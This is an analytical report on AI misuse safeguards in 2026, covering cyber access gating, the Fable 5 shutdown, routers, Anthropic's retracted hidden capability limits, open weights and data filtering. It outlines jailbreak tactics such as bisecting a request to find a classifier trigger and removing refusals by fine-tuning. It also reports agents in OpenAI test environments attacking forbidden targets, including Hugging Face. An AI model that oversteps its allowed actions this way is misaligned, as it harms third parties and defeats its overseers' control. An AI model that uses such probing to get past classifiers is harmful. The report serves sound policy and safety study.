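Giving different users different safeguards is easiest to defend for cybersecurity, where the same abilities can be helpful and dangerous. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that finding a flaw requires the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and an attacker could have combined them to get past one of Chrome's protections. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, but a criminal with the same model could have kept them secret.

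Safeguards do less good when attackers can get similar help elsewhere, as they can for much of what Fable blocks. Anthropic also admits that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Similar help seems harder to find for the most advanced work, judging by the difference between 166 and 948 exploits. How long that lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

The published evidence of danger is weaker for biology. Anthropic's main example is a test in which its models predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a simple virus's shell. The models outperformed specialized protein models without explicit training for the task. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and designing a dangerous virus would take much more. The benefits are more concrete. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of its experts'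 drug design work about ten times faster, and nine of 14 protein targets produced strong candidates for further study.

To tell attackers from legitimate users, a developer can judge the request or the person. Judging requests produces many false positives, because attackers are rare. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose the figure was exactly 5%, one session in 10,000 was malicious, and the classifiers caught every malicious session. They would flag 500 sessions out of 10,000, and 499 of those would be legitimate. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real proportion, but the same problem arises with any rare form of misuse.

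The average also doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards affect users. An accountant may never trigger them, but a biologist who used Fable 5 at launch would have received answers from the weaker model for most of her work. Anthropic has replied that it preferred to release the model quickly with overly broad safeguards rather than later with precise ones, and that it would narrow them over time. That is reasonable for a few months, if it does narrow them. Biologists who can't wait can apply for trusted access.

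Vetting users avoids some of these errors but gives private companies a lot of power. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security firms and laboratories get the best tools, and some applicants may compete with the two companies' partners or customers. O'Shei complains that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent programmers who maintain widely used free software have to deal with the flaws that others find.

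Both companies have tried to widen access. Anthropic said it would prioritize maintainers of critical open source software. OpenAI accepts individuals into Daybreak, offers $1 billion in Daybreak credits to defenders, and sponsors GPT-Rosalind for some academic labs. These measures make access cheaper and broader, but the companies still decide who gets it. Anthropic says it consults the US government on expanding access to Mythos, which gives a public authority a role in the process but does not necessarily provide public rules or a right of appeal.

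**Safeguards for everyone else.** Before Fable 5 launched, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do large-scale damage.

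Attackers who get into a vetted account don't need to jailbreak the safeguards that the developer has already lifted. They could steal a password, bribe an employee or apply under false pretenses, and they have more opportunities as a program admits more organizations. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and, since September 1, has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. By default, it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little against a dishonest person at an approved company.

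Vetting the user doesn't make the model reliable either. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a hard assignment in an environment with easy targets it is not allowed to attack. With no safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. That is a big improvement, though OpenAI designed the test around this particular failure.

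**Using the head start.** Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws by the time of the June expansion. But a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it and users install the fix. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argues that finding flaws at scale is now easy but fixing them is not, and that a large store of unfixed flaws could itself become a target.

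GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. Mozilla has a professional security team, but a volunteer who receives 50 reports in a week may need months to deal with them. The head start is therefore most useful to well-staffed organizations, unless programs pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

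The argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Security teams can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. The benefit of a head start is less clear in biology, because a new drug or vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software update.

### The US order of June 12, 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

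Although the directive did not require a general shutdown, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived. Anthropic's other models remained available.

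*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the case the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to check their automated systems as well as employees' accounts, since software can send requests to a restricted model without anyone choosing that model.

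According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique got past Fable's safeguards but didn't give attackers any new capability.

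Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported the government's power to block unsafe releases but called for a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

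On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Some users got the less restricted model back before the public got the safer one, which makes some sense because Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were.

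Fable returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

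The episode exposed a weakness in the second premise. Anthropic had sorted users by their work and organizations, but the government sorted them by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. The episode also shortened the head start, because approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other partners, including those abroad.

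The shutdown also showed how much control the developer and the government keep over a hosted model after its release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening and later return it to every customer with a new safeguard. A government could force the withdrawal with a letter, even though the company disagreed and the public saw little of the evidence. Businesses that build on a hosted model have to plan for both possibilities.

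## Hosted services that choose the model for each request

The provider of a hosted service can choose which model answers each message. Engineers call the part of the service that makes this choice a router. Two questions in one conversation may go to different models while the name on the screen stays the same.

Providers route requests partly to save money, since a small model can convert ounces to grams as well as a large one can. Routing can also match models to difficulty, so that a hard physics problem goes to a model that reasons at length, even if the user has never heard of that model. Usually the same choice serves both aims, but when a user reaches a usage limit, the provider switches to a cheaper model no matter how hard the next question is.

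Some hosted services also switch models for safety, either to a stronger model or to a weaker one. OpenAI has moved emotional conversations to models that reason more, expecting them to answer more carefully. Anthropic moves questions about hacking to a less capable model, whose answers could do less damage.

### The GPT-5 router

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists several models that OpenAI released as GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, though many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. The fast gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o and answered most questions. The slower gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, an earlier reasoning model, and answered harder ones. Each had a smaller "mini" version. ChatGPT also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which ran gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation.

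The router chose between the fast model and the thinking model in real time, based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached the usage limit, the mini versions answered further questions. API customers had direct access to gpt-5-thinking, its mini version and an even smaller one called nano, so they knew which model they were using.

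OpenAI kept training the router on data from its use, including how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. When a user switched from a quick answer to the thinking model, that was evidence that the router had chosen badly. The router could therefore change from week to week while the models behind it stayed the same. These changes would not necessarily improve it, since people sometimes prefer a fast, confident answer to a slow, correct one. Measured correctness helps with that problem only on questions whose answers someone can check.

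The choice of model affected safety, even between two models that a ChatGPT user would have known by the same name. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, with prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%, so gpt-5-main failed about 13 times as often (6.6% against 0.5%).

Users who reached the usage limit got the mini version of the thinking model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, and the mini version answered only 22% correctly. But the mini version also gave fewer wrong answers, 26% compared with 40%, because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

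### How the mix changes the error rate

Suppose a service has two models, one that makes errors on 2% of requests and one that makes errors on 0.5%. If the router sends 90% of requests to the weaker model, the error rate of the service as a whole is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 1.85%.

If the router sends only 60% to the weaker model, the rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 1.4%.

The service now makes about a quarter fewer errors, although neither model has changed. A provider that needed to save computing power could instead send more requests to the weaker model, and the service would get worse without a new model or version number.

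This calculation assumes that both models get the same kind of request, but a router is designed to send them different kinds. If the weaker model gets the easy 90% of requests and fails on 1% of them, while the stronger model gets the hard 10% and fails on 3%, the service fails on 1.2% of all requests. The stronger model has the higher failure rate only because its requests are harder. To compare the models fairly, a tester has to give both the same questions.

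An average also doesn't show the error rate of the weakest model a user may get. In the first example, a user whose requests all go to the weaker model gets a 2% error rate whether the split is 90/10 or 60/40. When the average falls from 1.85% to 1.4%, only users whose requests the router has moved to the stronger model benefit. Someone on a free plan who reaches the limit every day may benefit little.

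Averages are even less useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker can try to influence which model responds. Suppose the GPT-5 router had sent 90% of jailbreak attempts to gpt-5-thinking and the rest to gpt-5-main. With the failure rates from OpenAI's test, the average would have been 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6.6%, or about 1.1%. But an attacker who worded requests to look simple might have reached gpt-5-main most of the time and faced a failure rate of 6.6%. If ten attempts against gpt-5-main were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.934¹⁰, or about 49%, compared with about 5% against gpt-5-thinking. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large enough that someone assessing misuse should look at the least protected model an attacker can reach.

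### From the router back to a menu

OpenAI had meant the router to make ChatGPT simpler. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the old list of models to journalists as a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Over the first weekend, users complained that they had lost their favorite models, some of which they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Developers reported worse performance, and some users suspected that OpenAI was deliberately misleading them. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded an AI sales company, told Goldman that routing "feels like magic" when it works and "feels broken" when it doesn't.

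OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for pro users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed routing bugs. It also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, though Altman expected most people to want Auto (The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, also suspected that the router might be sending parts of one query to different models, whose answers could then contradict each other, but he couldn't confirm it. He still expected routing to last, partly because he thought single models had stopped improving much. Models released since then contradict this. His economic argument has held up better. Many facts stay true for years, so a provider can keep getting value from an older model by sending it questions about them. Robert Nishihara, who co-founded the AI company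 Anyscale, added that a provider can upgrade one model in a routing system without retraining the rest.

In September, OpenAI began using the router for safety. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate. The jailbreak results for GPT-5 are consistent with this.

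By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing this on a much wider set of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that users had identified a dedicated model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users. Their reaction was understandable, because they had just won that model back and OpenAI was now replacing it at the moments when they probably cared most about which model they were talking to.

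With GPT-5.1, Auto mode kept routing between models, but the fast model, Instant, could now also decide when to reason before answering (Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*). A single model can thus do part of a router's job. In both cases, users see that some answers take longer and are better. The difference matters to testers because routing between models changes which weights produce the answer, while Instant uses the same weights whether or not it reasons first.

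On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, to reasoning models, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Users who kept the default no longer got the stronger model on hard questions. OpenAI's stated aim was to give users more control over which model they used (Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025)). The change probably also saved OpenAI money, because the default was the fastest and cheapest model in its series. It affected hundreds of millions of people, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught them that slower answers are often better.

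Paying users kept some automatic switching for longer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI moved the Auto function into a configuration menu in March 2026. With GPT-5.5, a user who selected Instant could still get an answer from Thinking, and OpenAI noted that ChatGPT might not show any sign of the switch if the reasoning was brief.

ChatGPT now leaves most of the choice to the user. By late November 2026, paying users could set a thinking level from the options in their plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that GPT-6 Sol answers at the first four levels, Instant to Extra High, and that the next level, Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra. Moving between the first four levels therefore changes how much the same model reasons. Where the newer GPT-6.2 is available, the menu option "Latest" selects it at the lower levels. Free and Go users get a Luna model and can press a Think button for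 harder questions, but the button doesn't switch them to Sol.

Some automatic selection remains:

- At a usage limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 plan, a user who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro drops to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level.
- In ChatGPT Business, a setting controls whether Instant adds more thinking by itself.
- In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Instant no longer moves to a higher thinking level, except where the workspace has specialized medical routing. Older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

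When users reach a usage limit, a service can switch them to a model that they cannot select themselves. In July, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini for people who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant or Auto. OpenAI left the model out of the menu because it was only a fallback, so a reviewer who tried every option in the menu would have missed it.

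### When Fable hands a request to Opus

Claude Fable's router has a narrower purpose. Fable answers each request unless Anthropic's classifiers flag it, in which case the router hands it to another model. For approved Mythos users, this handover doesn't apply to requests in their own field.

The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including its memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. A student who asks for a summary of a folder may be switched from Fable to another model because one file discusses toxicology. It also seems possible for someone to plant such text on a web page so that AI agents running on Fable are switched to another model when they visit it.

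The model that takes over depends on the subject, and Anthropic has changed the rules several times.

| Subject of the flagged request | At launch, June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Fable with hidden limits, then Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 | No model; the request is blocked |

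The last row changed recently. In October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still listed attempts to extract Fable's summarized reasoning among the requests that could fall back to another model. Anthropic has moved the other subjects to Opus 5 but kept the older Opus 4.8 for hacking, probably because Opus 5 is too good at hacking to be a safe substitute. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which can block a request or pass it to an even less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

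Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model switches and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The model may soon switch again, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to rewrite the request or send it to a weaker model.

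Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal. It reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but the share of answers that Opus writes could be very different. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, 95 have 10 messages each and five have 50 each. If the classifiers flag all five long sessions at the start and the users stay on Opus, Opus writes 250 of the 1,200 answers, or about 21%. If the classifiers flag only the last message of each long session, Opus writes five. Long sessions probably trigger the classifiers more often, since Fable reads more material in them. The figure is from June, and Anthropic has revised the classifiers since.

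API requests don't switch models automatically unless the customer asks for it. A flagged request returns a refusal with a reason, and developers can write their own code to retry it elsewhere or have Anthropic's servers pass it to a fallback model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this difference between the apps and the API but doesn't explain it. The likely reason is that a person in a chat window wants an answer and can read the notice, whereas a program may run with nobody watching. A company that has tested Fable on its contracts may also prefer a clear failure to an answer from a model it hasn't tested, at a different price. Developers do have to check for the refusal, because it arrives with status code 200, which normally means success, and a program could otherwise treat it as an ordinary answer.

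The setting also affects test results. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress in a mode that blocked flagged requests. With fallback on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the flagged requests. Both results are correct for "Fable 5", but neither shows what the underlying model can do without the classifiers.

### The June 2026 dispute over hidden limits

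Fable 5's safeguards for frontier AI development originally worked differently from its other safeguards. If someone asked for help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. One paragraph of the 319-page system card that Anthropic published on June 9 said that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces it.

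Anthropic named three possible methods. It could modify the prompt, so that the model received different text from what the user had written. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how a model behaves. With this last method, the affected users would have been using slightly different weights from everyone else.

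Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models had become able to speed up AI development. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping those people.

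It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, then 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received a weakened answer. The share would have been lower if they were heavy users of Claude, but the effect on a small AI laboratory could still have been large.

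Critics objected within hours, some of them to the secrecy. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety".

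Other complaints would have applied equally to an open restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy gave strong support to the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about the policy's effect on cancer and Alzheimer's research that involves building AI. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently.

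Anthropic apologized the next day and told journalists that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. On June 11 it rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic also explained why it had initially hidden the limits. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time to get right. Hidden safeguards can have a narrower target, which the company said let it ship Fable sooner and with very few false positives.

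Showing notices has a drawback, because an attacker can use them to learn whether each request got past the classifier. Suppose one line in a 64-line request is enough to trigger it. The attacker can send half of the lines to learn which half contains the trigger, then repeat this with that half until he finds the line, which takes six tries, and reword it. Without notices, he has to judge from the quality of the answers, which is slow and unreliable. A developer that shows notices therefore needs a classifier that also catches reworded requests, and such a classifier will catch more harmless ones too. Anthropic warned users to expect this. It now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those about frontier AI development, to make coordinated probing more expensive.

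Still, Anthropic was right to reverse the policy, because the three ways of withholding help leave users in very different positions. Consider an engineer who asks for help with a slow training program. If Fable refuses, she knows she has to look elsewhere. If Opus answers under its own name, she has something to work with and knows a stronger model might do better. If Fable gives her a deliberately weakened answer, she may spend a week on a poor design because she believes it was the best Fable could do. She may also publish a comparison in which Fable does badly, which will mislead her readers too.

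Hidden limits also harm people who never trigger them, because a user who knows that the limits exist, but not when they apply, has reason to doubt every disappointing answer about machine learning. Even if the visible version had flagged ten times as much traffic, it would have flagged 0.3% of the total, and all of those users would have known what had happened.

Hidden limits resemble the routine practice of training models to be less useful for certain purposes, since users aren't told when that training affects an answer either. But such training applies to everyone who uses the model, so testers have a fair chance of finding it. Fable's hidden limits would have depended on the request, so a tester whose questions didn't trigger them would have measured a better model than some customers got. OpenAI's routing of emotional conversations was a milder case. It also switched models without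 notifying users, but they could ask which model was active, and OpenAI intended the replacement to give better answers.

The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison wrote at the time that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. In December, Fable's classifiers still covered what Anthropic calls a narrow set of frontier development tasks, including distributed training systems, chip design and low-level code for some unusual chips.

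## What changes when the weights can be downloaded

A provider can vet users, filter requests and switch models only when users reach the model through its service. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without that provider. The developer then permanently loses several ways of limiting misuse, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users also gain some things that no hosted service can give them.

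### What the developer can no longer do

A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Weights are ordinary files, so every download is a complete working copy that its owner can pass on. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from its own pages, it would only stop new downloads from there. Anthropic, in contrast, switched off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening. Being unable to withdraw a model is more serious because its abilities can grow after release. New software can get more out of the same weights, as OpenAI's harness did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer might reasonably judge a model harmless, turn out to be wrong a year later, and have no way to recall the copies.

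The safeguards in a developer's hosted service aren't included with the downloaded weights. A company that hosts the model for customers can build its own, but someone planning to use the model in an attack won't.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone who has the weights can change that behaviour. Safety training mostly affects when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have tried to make this training harder to undo, but that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have consistently defeated their methods. (A step is one round of adjusting the weights on a small batch of examples.) Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless material. When AISI tested open-weight models for hacking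 ability in 2026, refusals hardly interfered with the tests.

Nobody monitors how people use a downloaded model on their own machines. Anthropic reviews stored traffic from Fable, but the developer of a downloaded model receives no traffic to review. A provider can search its logs for attacks that used a hosted model, while evidence that a downloaded model was misused has to come from victims, investigators or the attackers. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

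Fixes don't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 that covered every customer at once, but Moonshot can only publish a better model and hope that people switch. Constantin reported that on Moonshot's own stress test, 8.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's claims were false, compared with 23.4% of K3's. A hospital that still runs K3 doesn't get that improvement until it installs the new model, and if it has fine-tuned K3 on its own records, it also has to repeat the fine-tuning. An attacker can keep whichever version has the weakest safeguards.

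### What users and researchers gain

Researchers who have the weights can study what happens inside a model. They can record its internal activity while it answers a question, alter part of that activity and see whether the answer changes. An API usually returns little more than the answer. AISI's Model Transparency team does some research that requires access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues published a set of models, some trained with certain data and some without it, so that other researchers can examine how leaving out the data changed the models.

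Open weights also make research easier to repeat. Suppose a sociologist uses a model to sort 50,000 political speeches by theme. If the model is hosted, its provider may have replaced it by the time a colleague wants to check her results. If she used an open-weight model, the colleague can run the same file at the same settings. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) argues that repeatability should matter more than benchmark scores when social scientists choose a model, and recommends starting with small, open ones. It also says researchers must check whether the output measures what it is supposed to, since a model can sort speeches with the same bias every time.

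People who run a model on their own hardware get more privacy because their requests stay on that hardware. A clinic can use a model to summarize patient notes without sending them to another company or relying on that company's promises to delete them. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI keeps even deleted prompts for 30 days. A developer can't offer the clinic this privacy without also letting attackers use the model unsupervised. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company lose much of the privacy, since the host receives their requests.

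Open weights also make users less dependent on one supplier. Customers of a closed model may build up prompts that work well only with that model, which lets the company charge them more. Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price. The open-weight models AISI tested were cheap even at their developers' advertised prices. One long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got equally far. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

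A government also could not use a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5 to disable copies of Kimi K3 that people run themselves. This is a clear advantage for a European hospital, but a serious problem for a government that has just discovered a serious danger.

Users can also keep a downloaded model after its developer stops offering it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, users got it back only because the company reversed its decision. A company that has spent months testing a downloaded model can keep using it for as long as it has machines to run it. Storing its own copy is safer than relying on a download site, though. Stoltz and colleagues point out that companies own the main sites where people download weights, and those sites can remove files.

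The broadest argument for open weights is that they make power over AI less concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, but nobody needs their approval to download Kimi K3 and adapt it to a new purpose. Open weights do much less to spread the power to make models. Few organizations can afford to train a model as large as Kimi K3, and any of them can stop publishing weights, as Meta has done with its strongest models. The supply of hardware is also concentrated. Stoltz and colleagues report that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and that three American companies provide more than half of all cloud computing.

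### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filters

Each host decides which protections to add, so the same weights can be much safer on one service than on another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek measured the effect of such protections on R1, the reasoning model whose weights it published in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) rates the safety of the model itself as moderate, comparable with GPT-4o's, and as superior when DeepSeek's external "risk control system" is running.

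According to a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that system compares each user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message, R1's answer and a list of 11 safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of the standards, and the service can then retract it.

DeepSeek wrote 560 test questions in Chinese, on subjects from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English. To test resistance to jailbreaks, it combined these questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o classified every response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek checked a sample of these labels and found that they matched human judgments more than 95% of the time.

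| | R1 alone | R1 with risk controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Refusals of direct questions | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusals of jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% |

Under jailbreaks, R1 without the controls did far worse than any other model in the comparison. With the controls on, it gave fewer unsafe answers than OpenAI's o1 (12.1%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.2%). The results for those two models include any external filters their developers used, so comparing them with R1 without the controls would be misleading.

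The controls worked mainly by making the system refuse more often. For direct questions, the share of safe answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, presumably because the system retracted some answers that had been fine. The share of unsafe answers fell by much more, so the tradeoff seems worthwhile for a public chat service. It would be less attractive to a company whose employees often ask legitimate questions about crime or medicine.

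DeepSeek also reported that R1 scored 35.0 on HarmBench, a public safety test, without the controls and 89.3 with them. It found that R1 did poorly on the test's copyright questions, for example by printing song lyrics on request. The result is less alarming than it looks, because such failures are a legal problem for a host but weak evidence of whether R1 would help someone build a weapon.

DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar system, and it published the instructions it gives V3 so that they can. The extra checks cost money and the refusals annoy customers, so a host that competes on price has reasons not to build one. Hosts can also add different instructions or quantize the weights, which can change R1's behavior in other ways.

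Downloadable models released since R1 still lack strong built-in safeguards. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in 2026. According to results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can protect a downloadable model more durably by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If the model has never learned the material, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and has to obtain the material and teach it to the model, which takes more data, money and skill.

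O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this in 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of all but one model.

The training-data filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which an AI model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest, about 8% of the main dataset, go to a classifier meant to separate dangerous texts from ordinary biology. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more blocklist terms. Filtering with both stages used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

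The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

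On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, while their general knowledge was unaffected. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in, and the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defenses that developers add after pre-training could withstand less than a tenth as much. Further training on Wikipedia articles also did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the best rival defenses, circuit breaking, which tries to scramble a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject.

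Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous text when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods work better together, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They also tried teaching models false biology to lower their test scores, but this often raised the scores instead.

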